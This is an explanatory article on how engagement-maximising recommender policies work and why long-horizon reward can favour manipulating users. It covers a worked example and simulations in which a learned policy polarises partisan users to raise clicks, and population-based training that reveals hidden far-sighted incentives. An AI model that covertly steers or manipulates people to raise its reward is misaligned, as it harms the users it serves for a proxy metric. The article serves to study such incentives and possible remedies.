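# Harmful strategies in engagement-maximising recommender systems, and where they can be controlled

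## How a recommender policy chooses what to show

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items from a large collection to show a particular person. Such systems order the posts on Facebook and Instagram, fill YouTube's home page, choose stories for Google News and queue songs on streaming services. Most use statistical models that engineers train on records of what people clicked, watched, shared or skipped. The service uses the models' predictions to decide what to show next. The learned rule for this decision is the *recommender policy*, which some authors call a curation policy or a curator algorithm.

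Social media companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits. These represent attention the companies can sell to advertisers, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) argued in *Unknowable Manipulators* that a curator algorithm with plentiful user data and constant feedback could learn to manipulate its users because manipulation keeps them engaged, even if nobody at the company intended it. Judging that claim requires knowing what the policy computes, what its training rewards, and where the user comes into the calculation.

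### One feed request

Suppose Dana opens a social media app. The service already has a log of her explicit actions, such as likes, comments and shares, and implicit ones, such as how long she lingered on a post. This kind of observable use is usually called *engagement*. The term also covers clicks, watch time and return visits, but not whether Dana was glad she spent the time.

After Dana taps, and before the first post appears on her screen, the service cuts millions of posts down to a short list. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs the usual sequence of steps from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes posts that break the platform's rules, typically for all users, and every later step is personalised to Dana.

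The next step, candidate retrieval, has to use little computation per post because the pool is so large. Thorburn and colleagues put the number of posts left after this step at roughly 500, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts it at some 1,700 on X (formerly Twitter). *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the standard design, in which one neural network turns what the service knows about Dana into a list of numbers and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The service multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and fetches the posts with the highest totals.

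A larger model then estimates the probability that Dana will like each candidate, comment on it, share it and so on. *Recommended Selves* (2026) cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who formulates the underlying question as how users similar to her engaged with similar posts. Engineers train this model only for accuracy, and a perfect predictor of comments would not favour posts that draw comments. The formula that turns the predictions into a ranking introduces that tendency.

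### The value model

The *value model* combines the predicted actions into one score per post. In its basic form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(comment) + w₃ × Pr(share) + …

The service sorts the candidates by this score. This example uses invented predictions of how Dana would respond to two posts, a recipe and an argument about local parking. A like has weight 1 and a share has weight 2; only the weight of a comment changes.

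| Post | Pr(like) | Pr(comment) | Pr(share) | Score if a comment weighs 2 | Score if a comment weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Parking argument | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

With the lower weight, the recipe ranks first, scoring 0.28 (0.20 + 0.02 + 0.06) against 0.22 (0.08 + 0.10 + 0.04) for the parking argument. If Dana, the posts and the predictions about her stay the same, the parking argument moves ahead once a comment weighs more than 3.5. It leads by a wide margin at the higher weight.

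Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish predicting reactions, which is a forecasting task, from deciding how much each reaction is worth, which is a judgement the platform makes. They also draw attention to the use of a sum, in which any action can substitute for any other at a fixed rate. If a comment weighs ten times as much as a like, a comment probability one percentage point higher makes up for a like probability ten points lower. A post that nobody will comment on can still reach the top through likes.

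Companies set the weights in several ways. Thorburn and colleagues list negative weights for signs of disapproval (a tap on "see fewer posts like this"), weights that differ from user to user, and weights that an automated search picks to raise an overall measure such as retention. Engineers also revise weights when the interface changes, since a bigger like button, for example, collects more likes and each one then means less. Chen, Wang and colleagues report in *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) that a new term goes live within hours on Instagram, where the value model is a formula rather than a learned function.

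Thorburn and colleagues read the public record as showing that no platform ranks by engagement alone. Value models also contain terms that raise or lower a post's score for other reasons, such as an estimate that it is low-quality news. "Optimising for engagement" therefore means that engagement terms dominate the score, and how much they dominate has to be measured for each service.

### From the ranked list to new training data

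The value model scores each post separately, so posts about one outrage can fill the top of the list. A re-ranking step adds variety, for instance by penalising successive posts from the same author. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) notes that a narrower feed may engage people more in the short term but spoil the service for them over time. A company that wants engagement therefore has its own reason to show variety. The service also inserts advertisements and filters out posts that are too old or that Dana has already seen. On X, such filters run both before and after ranking.

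Dana scrolls. The service logs what she does with each post, and engineers use her responses, together with everyone else's, to retrain the models.

The log is a skewed sample of Dana's tastes. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people respond more to whatever is at the top, regardless of its merit, and that a post may have no clicks because the service never showed it. Each version of the policy therefore determines part of the data that engineers use to build the next version. Dana's tastes are also part of this feedback loop, because a month of seeing arguments about parking may give her a new interest in the subject.

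### Recommendation as a Markov decision process

A one-off ranking formula has no place for that second loop. Reinforcement learning does. In this branch of machine learning a program improves a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical feedback, and the standard mathematical description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set one up for media feeds. It has five parts:

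- The state is what the system has on record at a given moment, mostly recent responses to recommendations. An example is a table of clicks by topic over the last hour, six hours and day.
- The action is the item, or the bundle of items, that the system shows.
- The reward is the number that the learner is trained to increase, usually built from clicks, likes or other engagement.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
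- The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts against a reward now.

A policy, in these terms, is a rule that selects an action in each state. Training adjusts the rule so as to raise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present recommendation and the later terms are the rewards that follow it. The value model resembles a reward but differs in timing. It adds up actions that Dana will probably take, before she sees anything, whereas a reward adds up what she did.

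The discount factor, γ, sets the policy's *horizon*, meaning how far ahead the consequences of a recommendation count in training. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight when γ = 0.9 and about 90 per cent when γ = 0.99. A *myopic* policy is trained with γ = 0, so only the immediate response counts.

In an invented example, a video service can show either a funny clip or the first episode of a series. The clip yields 10 minutes of watching now and 4 minutes on each of the next two visits. The episode yields 6 minutes now and 8 on each of the next two visits, because some viewers continue the series. A myopic policy, which counts only the current visit, picks the clip. A policy that also counts the later visits, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, picks the episode, because its discounted total is 19.7 minutes against 16.8 for the clip. The longer horizon is not harmful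 here, and viewers may well prefer the series. But the policy has selected an item for its effect on later behaviour, which a myopic policy can do only by accident.

A myopic policy still has later effects on people, but its training does not count them. A service can also optimise over a longer horizon without reinforcement learning, which De Pasquale and colleagues regard as still largely experimental in production recommenders. A company does this when it picks its value-model weights for their effect on retention.

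### The user as part of the environment

None of the five parts represents Dana herself. The state contains her clicks, which are only evidence of her *internal state*, meaning the preferences, beliefs, mood and habits that produce her behaviour. The system cannot observe these directly.

Two users with the same recorded history can respond differently to the next recommendation. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform. The platform recommends the same three articles on student politics to both, and both click on all three. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, so the system makes the same forecast for both when the next article is on federal politics, although Alice is more likely to read it. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the user's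 hidden interests to the model as a separate variable, which causally influences the user's next response and is itself influenced by past recommendations.

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever reacts to the policy's actions without being under its direct command. A chess program's environment includes the opponent. A recommender's environment includes the user's mind, on the same grounds. De Pasquale and colleagues write the relation as a pair of equations, here in words:

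next internal state = f(present internal state, what the feed shows)

response = g(present internal state, what the feed shows)

A recommendation can raise engagement through g, by suiting the user as she is now, or through f, by changing her and so how she responds later. The log contains only her responses, so it is hard to tell these two effects apart. Better records reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Albanie and colleagues allow the recorded state to include an estimate of the user's mental state, but her clicks depend on her actual mental state, not the estimate.

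### Preference shift and manipulation

A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants that is caused by what the system showed her. The cause is hard to establish because people also change for other reasons, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) stress in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Comparing a user with her earlier self would attribute all of those changes to the feed. Isolating the recommender's effect requires an estimate of the "natural shift", the change that would have occurred without the recommender, but it is not obvious whether "without" means a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's, or no platform at all. A shift is also not bad in itself, since a reader whose news feed corrects a false belief has changed for the better.

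*Manipulation* is more contested. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing definitions by four criteria, which different authors combine differently.

A recommender system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward the system receives in training. The policy may still not learn the behaviour if there is too little data or the learner is too weak.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows and assents, and from coercion, where she knows but does not assent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation entirely in terms of covertness, as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. The criterion is hard to apply to feeds because hardly anyone understands how a ranking system works,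 so on a loose reading almost every recommendation is covert.

Harm also requires a comparison. An action harms a person, on one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, if she would have been better off on balance without it. Some authors don't require harm and count all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would include software that orders mathematics exercises to help pupils learn more.

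Definitions of manipulation disagree most sharply over whether it requires intent. Albanie and colleagues say it does, defining manipulation as *deliberately* influencing behaviour to benefit some objective. Other definitions in Carroll and colleagues' survey don't require intent. One philosopher requires only that the manipulator pursue an aim and be reckless about the means. Saying that software has intent doesn't imply that it is conscious. Carroll and colleagues propose that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.

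Including intent in the definition of manipulation excludes accidents. A policy that is still trying out actions at random may happen to show someone something harmful, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses intent to separate such incidental manipulation from a systematic pattern. But intent is hard to measure. Formal tests depend on what the system foresaw, and many learned policies contain no explicit model of the world that an investigator could inspect. A legal rule that requires proof of intent may therefore never apply. A workable substitute is to test whether the behaviour is systematic, meaning that the policy adapts to changing circumstances to maintain its influence.

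These criteria require different kinds of evidence. An experiment that changes some people's feeds but not others' can show that a feed affects people. Calling the effect harmful also requires a judgement about what would have been better for them. Neither finding shows that a policy learned the harmful behaviour because it increased its reward. A feed may make people angrier because many of the available posts are angry, whatever the reward. Tracing the effect to the reward requires evidence about training, such as the behaviour fading when engineers change what the reward measures.

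### Points of control

A *point of control* is a stage of the pipeline at which an operator or a regulator can constrain the policy. In pipeline order, the points are:

1. data and feedback signals: what the service logs and what it uses for training;
2. the reward: which responses count, and with what weights;
3. the learning objective and its horizon: which later consequences training credits to a recommendation;
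4. the output: which items may appear, how often, in what order and through what interface;
5. outside inspection: audits, access to data for researchers, and legal liability.

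## Why maximising long-run reward can favour harmful means

A reward based on clicks counts every click equally, whether the system found a post that suited the user or changed the user so that she clicks more. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The score rises if the system gets better at predicting, but also if users become easier to predict or the unpredictable ones leave. The designers wanted only the first of these, but the score rewards accuracy however the system achieves it.

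### The 2017 argument

Albanie and colleagues used this gap to warn about social networks. They argue that a large network's curator algorithm has a detailed history of every user, learned models complex enough to encode strategies that no engineer can read, and rapid feedback on how people respond to what they see. It can therefore try many ways of arranging content and keep the ones that raise its objective. Some of these may work by manipulating people, and nobody may notice, because the strategy exists only as millions of numbers inside a neural network.

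Earlier writers had worried about manipulation by a future superintelligence, but Albanie and colleagues thought the technology of 2017 was enough to manipulate people. They define manipulation as deliberate. Since the operator doesn't intend to manipulate anyone, the algorithm must be acting deliberately, but only in the sense that its choices depend systematically on how they affect the objective.

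They sort manipulation into three orders, which they explain with a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks:

- First-order manipulation is direct, and its aim is plain. The owner asks customers to buy another drink.
- Second-order manipulation is indirect, but its aim is still plain. The owner puts up advertisements of other customers enjoying themselves, which arouse a desire for a drink.
- Third-order manipulation is indirect, and the target does not see how it works. The owner hands out free snacks that are heavily salted, and the customers get thirsty.

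The order depends partly on the target, since a regular who knows about the salt can see what the snacks are for. Personal information adds more options. For example, an unscrupulous owner who overhears enough about a customer's private life could get him sacked so that he has more time to drink.

The online examples in the paper follow the same pattern. A curator that sells advertising for energy drinks can show the ads when a student is up late before an exam. A more sophisticated curator could choose content that exhausts her or, over a longer period, disrupts her sleep. A curator that sells dating-site memberships could encourage a group of friends to talk in ways that exclude one of them, then advertise to the lonely one. Albanie and colleagues accept that some of these strategies might benefit the user, who may pass the exam or meet someone.

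These are thought experiments. The one real example is the 2016 United States presidential election, when companies seeking advertising revenue found by trial and error that targeted fake political stories drew clicks, and then produced as many as they could. Albanie and colleagues say that even a fairly simple curator algorithm could have found the same strategy. That may be right, but in this case people found it. The episode is evidence that a click-based payoff favoured the stories, but it does not show whether a recommender policy would have learned to promote them for that reason.

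### What game-playing programs show

Albanie and colleagues use video games as evidence that algorithms find such strategies. They write that a Google system trained on an Atari boxing game learned to trap its opponent in a corner, which guaranteed victory, and suggest that a curator could find similar "cheats" in human behaviour.

The paper they cite, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), doesn't contain this example. Its program was trained on seven games, and boxing was not one of them. A later version did play Boxing, according to *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), but that paper doesn't describe a corner trick. Mnih and colleagues do mention programs that exploited design flaws in Atari games, but attribute them to a different, evolutionary method that repeatedly replayed identical sequences using the emulator's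 reset function. They doubted that strategies found this way would survive small random disturbances.

A better example comes from Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. The later program learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it. Kumaran and Hassabis call this strategy surprisingly far-sighted, and PBS reported that the research team had not thought of it. But tunnelling is a good way to play the game, so it is a poor model of a harmful strategy.

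OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) uses the boat-racing game Coast Runners as an example of a badly specified reward. According to DeepMind (2020), the agent received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. This was meant to help it finish the race quickly, but it changed which policy was best, so the boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. A recommender that uses clicks as a proxy for a good feed has a similar problem.

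The analogy is weaker on how such strategies are learned. Mnih and colleagues trained their 2013 program for 10 million frames in games with fixed rules. A recommender cannot restart a user and try again, and users differ from one another, change for reasons of their own, and can leave. The program fell furthest short of human performance on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and they attributed this to the need for strategies that extend over long time scales. Changing someone's tastes for later gain is such a strategy. However, learning methods have advanced a great deal since 2013, and a platform with millions of users can run trials in parallel that a game program runs in sequence.

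The games are evidence that training may well find an unintended strategy if that strategy earns more reward and the learner can reach it. Whether a feed offers such a strategy depends on how its recommendations affect users and their later engagement.

### The path through the user

Kasirzadeh and Evans answer that question with a *causal influence diagram*. Everitt, Carey and colleagues developed this technique in *Agent Incentives* (2021) to work out what a learning system has an incentive to influence. The diagram is a graph whose arrows represent causal influence and never form a loop. Squares are decisions, diamonds are rewards and circles are everything else. An arrow into a square marks information that is available when the decision is made.

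For a media feed, let Aₜ be the recommendation at step t, Sₜ the recorded state (the log of recent responses), Rₜ the reward, and θₜ the part of the user's interests that the log does not capture. A recommendation can reach a reward by two kinds of route:

Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ

Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

The shorter route is how recommendation ordinarily works. Dana sees a post she likes and clicks on it, the log records the click, and the click earns reward. In the route through θ, the post changes Dana's interests, which affect how she responds to the next post, and that response earns reward one step later. Longer versions of this route pass through many steps of θ before reaching a reward.

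A variable on such a route has an *instrumental control incentive*: the learner can raise its reward by changing that variable. Everitt and colleagues define this formally with a thought experiment that isolates the effect a recommendation has by changing Dana's opinions. Dana sees the posts she would see under an optimal policy, but has the opinions she would have had after some other post. If this changes her expected clicks, and the same is true for every optimal policy, there is an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

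A recommender has an incentive to influence something if its recommendations can affect that thing and doing so would increase its reward. This gives it an incentive to influence a user's later opinions, but not the ones the user held before opening the app, since no recommendation can change those. Everitt and colleagues suggest, for example, that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir strong emotions could raise the click rate.

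A variable is also excluded if the feed changes it but it has no effect on reward. Suppose a feed worsened people's eyesight, but eyesight did not affect clicks. Every optimal policy might cause this harm, but it would be a side effect because training would not favour it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to a reward. "Admits" means that some set of numbers that fits the diagram produces the incentive, though the real numbers may not. Without such a chain, no incentive is possible. The method also does not measure how strong an incentive is, requires the analyst to know the causal relations already, and works poorly when those relations change over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans draw the arrow from recommendation to interests because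 what people read plausibly changes what interests them, but estimating the size of that change requires evidence about people.

### A worked example

The following illustrative example shows when the route through θ yields more long-run reward. Most of its values come from one simulated user in the study by Kasirzadeh and Evans, but the multiplier of 1.1 is invented.

A user with firm political views clicks posts from her own side with probability 0.4 and posts from the opposing side with probability 0.1. Each opposing post she is shown irritates her and strengthens her loyalties, which multiplies her probability of clicking an aligned post by 1.1, up to a maximum of 0.75. These increases are permanent, and aligned posts don't change her click probabilities. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the general idea from research in which large amounts of opposing content increased polarisation, and they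 call their version greatly simplified.

The system makes 30 recommendations. If it opens with k opposing posts and shows aligned ones from then on, then

expected clicks = 0.1k + (30 − k) × min(0.4 × 1.1ᵏ, 0.75)

| Opposing posts at the start | Probability of clicking an aligned post afterwards | Expected clicks over 30 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 12.86 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 15.63 |
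| 7 | 0.75 | 17.95 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 16.00 |

Seven opposing posts is the best number, because by then the user has reached the ceiling and any more would waste recommendations. Steering her this way yields almost 50% more clicks than giving her what she already liked.

The steering plan produces more clicks only in the long run. After seven recommendations, it has produced 0.7 expected clicks, compared with 2.8 for the plan that shows only aligned posts. Their totals become equal at the thirteenth recommendation. An engineer who looked at the first week's results, for example, could easily conclude that the steering policy was broken.

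Whether a steering post raises total reward depends on how many later recommendations the system counts. The post loses 0.3 clicks now (0.4 − 0.1) and adds 0.04 to each later aligned post. Seven later posts return 0.28 clicks and eight return 0.32, so steering once raises the total only if the system counts at least nine recommendations, including the steering post. With an endless horizon and a discount factor γ, the later gains add up to 0.04γ / (1 − γ), which exceeds 0.3 once γ is above about 0.88. A myopic policy counts only the immediate loss. Kasirzadeh and Evans used γ = 0.999, at which discounting over 30 steps makes almost no difference.

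The user's own interests appear nowhere in this arithmetic. If she would rather not be so partisan, the expected clicks are the same.

### Learnable tampering and exploited tampering

*User tampering* means influencing a user's internal state in order to get higher reward later. Kasirzadeh and Evans define it at two levels, to distinguish a strategy that would increase reward from one that some policy has learned.

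User tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at some step. Here, an instrumental goal means that the system can change those interests (an instrumental control incentive) and that a particular change raises its expected reward. The worked example meets both conditions. If the multiplier were 1.02 instead of 1.1, the system could still change the user's interests, but no amount of steering would raise its expected reward within 30 recommendations.

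A system *exploits* user tampering if its learned policy depends on this influence. The test compares that policy with the one the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two policies choose differently in even one state, the system exploits user tampering. In the worked example, recommendations have no such effect when the multiplier is 1. Opposing posts then only reduce reward, so the hypothetical policy shows aligned posts throughout. A policy that opens with seven opposing posts differs from it and therefore exploits user tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that a standard learning algorithm learned a broadly similar policy in their simulation.

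The definition is exact but hard to use outside a simulator, because nobody can switch off the influence of recommendations on real people and train the system again. A system can also meet it without harming anyone, as the video service that preferred the series to the funny clip could. The two policies can differ even when neither is steering users. A system trained on people whose interests change may interpret a run of clicks differently from one trained on people whose interests stay the same, and recommend different things for that reason alone. "Exploits" therefore means only that influence on users affected what the policy learned.

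### Tampering with transitions

Kasirzadeh and Evans do not accept that this behaviour amounts to a system rigging its own reward, though they accept the intuition behind that description. The user's response decides whether a recommendation earns a reward, so the user seems to be part of the reward function, and changing the user seems like changing the rules of scoring.

Tampering with a reward function means changing how it evaluates a given outcome. For example, a cleaning robot might learn what counts as a tidy room from its owner's instructions. If the robot influenced those instructions so that a mess counted as tidy, the robot's score would rise even though the room was the same. Formally, the reward depends on hidden parameters that have a correct, intended value. The agent's actions don't change that value, but the agent gains reward by corrupting its own estimate of it.

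In the media feed, a click earns a reward of 1 both before and after the steering, but the probability that the user clicks rises from 0.4 to 0.75. That probability is part of the transition function, so the system has changed how its environment behaves. The same holds if the reward comes from a satisfaction survey. A user whose standards have dropped gives higher marks, while the formula that turns marks into reward stays the same.

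The classification matters for choosing a remedy. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering require that hidden parameters have no influence on the next state, a condition called uninformativity. A recommender cannot meet this condition, because the user's hidden interests affect what she clicks, and her clicks are the state. Removing the clicks from the record would satisfy the condition, but the system would then have no way to learn which recommendations worked. The remedies also assume an intended value that the agent's actions cannot change, but a user's interests change with what she sees, sometimes for good reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans find that only one of the proposals might transfer to recommenders, a reward based on the engagement predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. It would need an estimate of how those preferences shift naturally.

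### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

The causal diagram describes a learner's situation but not how it learns, which Krueger and colleagues add. They study *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a learner's input data caused by its own outputs. In a recommender, existing users' interests may change, as in the worked example, or the mix of users may change, as when inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and puts off moderate ones. Either change can register as an improvement in performance.

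They distinguish three conditions an incentive can be in:

| An incentive is | if | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| present | the behaviour would raise performance | steering yields 17.95 expected clicks instead of 12 |
| revealed | the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training | a learner that counts all 30 steps can credit later clicks to early posts; a myopic one should not |
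| pursued | the learner actually behaves that way | the trained policy opens with opposing posts |

These terms overlap awkwardly with those of Kasirzadeh and Evans. Their "learnable" sounds like "revealed" but is closer to "present", because it depends on whether tampering would raise expected reward. Their "exploits" roughly corresponds to "pursued".

A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little data, because it is too weak, because a competing incentive is stronger, or by chance. For example, a system might find it easier to improve its predictions than to learn which posts will drive unpredictable users away. So when a recommender shows no sign of steering its users, the result is hard to interpret. The incentive may be hidden from it, in which case a bigger model should not steer them either. Or the model may be too weak to exploit an incentive it can already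 detect, in which case a stronger model might succeed. Krueger and colleagues dealt with this ambiguity by building test environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

A hidden incentive can also start to affect behaviour without any change to the reward. The usual cause is an *outer loop*, meaning any process that selects among trained models by their results. Suppose a company trains many myopic recommenders, and one happens to show this user a burst of opposing posts at the start. If the company compares the models on total clicks over 30 recommendations and keeps the best, it will keep that one, even though each model was trained only to maximise immediate clicks.

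Krueger and colleagues studied an automated version called population-based training. It trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies from the best fifth, and randomly adjusts the learners' settings before training resumes. In their small tests, this was enough to produce far-sighted behaviour in learners whose own discount factor was zero. They conclude that choosing a learning algorithm, like choosing a reward, is part of specifying what a system should do. An operator who doesn't know that their training setup hides an incentive from the learner can expose it with a routine engineering change.

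Hiding an incentive from the system doesn't forbid the behaviour it encourages, which may still happen by accident. It also doesn't give the system an incentive to keep people's preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues see the lack of that incentive as an advantage, because people should remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

### What has to be true

Maximising long-run reward favours harmful means only if the learner plans ahead and three other conditions hold. The feed must actually influence users, the learner must be able to detect that influence in the logs, and using it must increase long-run reward after subtracting any losses it causes. The worked example assumed the influence, supplied its exact size, and left out some of the losses.

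This strategy increases total clicks only if its influence on the user lasts long enough. If the user's heightened loyalty wore off after five aligned posts, showing either one or seven opposing posts would lose more clicks than it gained. Experiments with people are needed to find out how long such effects last, because a causal diagram cannot show this.

Detecting the influence requires variety in what the system has shown. If earlier versions of the policy gave this kind of user only aligned posts, the logs contain no data on how opposing posts affect her. Even with variety, small effects are hard to detect without large samples. Distinguishing a click rate of 0.44 from one of 0.40 with conventional statistical confidence takes about 2,400 users per group, which a large platform can easily supply. The effect of seven opposing posts in a row, a rise from 0.40 to 0.75, would be detectable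 with about 30 users per group, but only after that sequence has been tried. With three kinds of post, there are 2,187 possible sequences of seven, and real catalogues hold far more than three kinds. A learner can reach the full sequence gradually if each step raises the reward a little, as in the example, but it may never find a sequence that raises the reward only when complete.

Steering also has drawbacks that the example ignored, most obviously that annoyed users leave. Suppose each opposing post carried a one-in-ten chance that the user quit for good. Showing her seven would then lower the expected total to about 8.8 clicks, compared with 12 from leaving her alone, and showing her fewer opposing posts would not beat 12 either.

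A harmless strategy can sometimes earn the most clicks. If the catalogue also held cookery posts that this user clicked 62 per cent of the time, showing her only cookery would yield 18.6 expected clicks, more than any steering plan in the table. A policy that maximised clicks would then not try to change her politics, but only because cookery posts earned more clicks.

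## Changing users so that they are easier to satisfy

The steering plan in the worked example relied on information about how the user would react. A learning algorithm starts without that information and has to find the plan by trial and error. Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to test whether a standard algorithm would find it.

### Learning to polarise

Their recommender picks a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for the same user 30 times in a row. It sees how often it has picked each source and how often the user clicked, and it earns 1 for every click. It has no information about the user's politics, or about whether they can change. The five simulated users differ in how likely they are to click:

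| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule by hand. It works as in the worked example, except that the multiplier varies randomly around an average above 1. The rule applies to left-wing and right-wing users but not to centrists, and nobody leaves.

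The learning algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step. Recent research on media recommenders mostly combines it with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the basic version because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas a neural network might have settled on a good, harmless policy even if a harmful one earned more reward. The experiment therefore tests which policy earns the most reward in this small world, but it remains an open question whether a large neural network would find that policy.

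They trained the algorithm on users drawn at random from the five, then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each. With left-wing users, the policy showed left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of an episode, which allowed it to profile the user from her clicks. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although she seldom clicked them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which she now clicked more often. With right-wing users the policy did the same with left and right swapped, so it was not pushing everyone to the left.

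The centrist user saw mostly centrist posts throughout. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as further evidence that the policy had learned the causal link between its recommendations and the users' interests. The result does suggest that training led the recommender to treat the users it could change differently from the one it couldn't. It isn't evidence that real moderates resist polarisation, because the simulation has no rule by which a centrist user could become polarised.

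The same three phases appeared with four users absent from training: two more extreme partisans and two partisans who rarely clicked centrist posts. The policy had not just memorised the five profiles it was trained on. But the new users' tastes changed by the same polarisation rule as in training, so the test did not show whether the phases would appear with users whose tastes change differently.

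Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learned policy with a crude baseline that recommends at random for the first ten steps and then always picks the source with the best click rate so far. The baseline earned a similar total reward. They find this worrying because repeated training runs still converged on the harmful policy, even though a milder one was available with little loss of reward.

If steering earned only slightly more than the baseline, a modest penalty for each opposing post, such as a small chance that the user quits, could make the milder baseline the better policy. But even the baseline could polarise users by accident while the operator is finding out what they like. About three of its ten random picks come from the opposing source, and with the worked example's multiplier of 1.1, three such posts would raise a strong partisan's click rate from 0.40 to 0.53.

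### How selection reveals a hidden incentive

The Q-learning recommender was designed to count future clicks, so an operator might hope to avoid the problem by using a myopic learner, which counts only immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues examined this approach using two *unit tests*, a programming term for small checks of a single behaviour. In each test, the learner can score better either in the intended way or by changing its own future inputs, and it fails if it changes its inputs to score better.

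One test is a prediction problem. In each round the learner guesses two random numbers that average zero, so guessing zero for both gives the lowest expected error in that round. But if the first guess is above 0.5, the second number will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. If the second number has a variance of 1, it reduces the expected squared error in the next round by 1.

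The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Here the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the present round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round, while always defecting averages −0.5. Cooperating resembles showing the opposing post in the worked example, since it gives up reward now for a larger gain later. A myopic learner should therefore defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

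Plain training passed both tests almost every time, since it credited each choice only with its immediate result.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, the outer loop that replaces the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best fifth. They left the reward and each learner's discount factor unchanged, but the learners often failed. Failure was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner. It was also more common when copying happened more often, which gave that learner's behaviour more chances to spread. Population-based training copies what a learner has learned as well as its settings, so it can select the behaviour directly.

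The obvious explanation is that the outer loop optimises reward over more rounds than the learners do. Krueger and colleagues checked this by replacing the outer loop with one that adjusted the learners to maximise their total reward over the last few rounds. The learners then failed only when the total covered more than one round, as expected under this explanation.

But population-based training produced failures even when it compared the learners after every round. The likely reason is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it is already receiving the benefit when the learners are compared. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting, earns 0.5, and is copied over a cooperator. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, but the original defector earns −0.5, the lowest score in the group.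 The next copy therefore overwrites that defector instead of another cooperator, and defection does not spread.

The same correlation can mislead a single myopic learner. In 10 of 30 runs without any outer loop, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero learned to cooperate most of the time. It did so only from a contrived start, with an artificial memory and a fixed opening state; otherwise it always learned to defect. This finding is weaker than the one on population-based training, but it shows that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

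Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which runs several learners in parallel on separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every round. When a learner cooperates, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next and raises that learner's score instead, so selection no longer favours cooperation. With context swapping, results on both unit tests returned to nearly the level of plain training, although as many as 20 per cent of moves were still cooperative with ten learners and a comparison after every round.

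### A simulated news service

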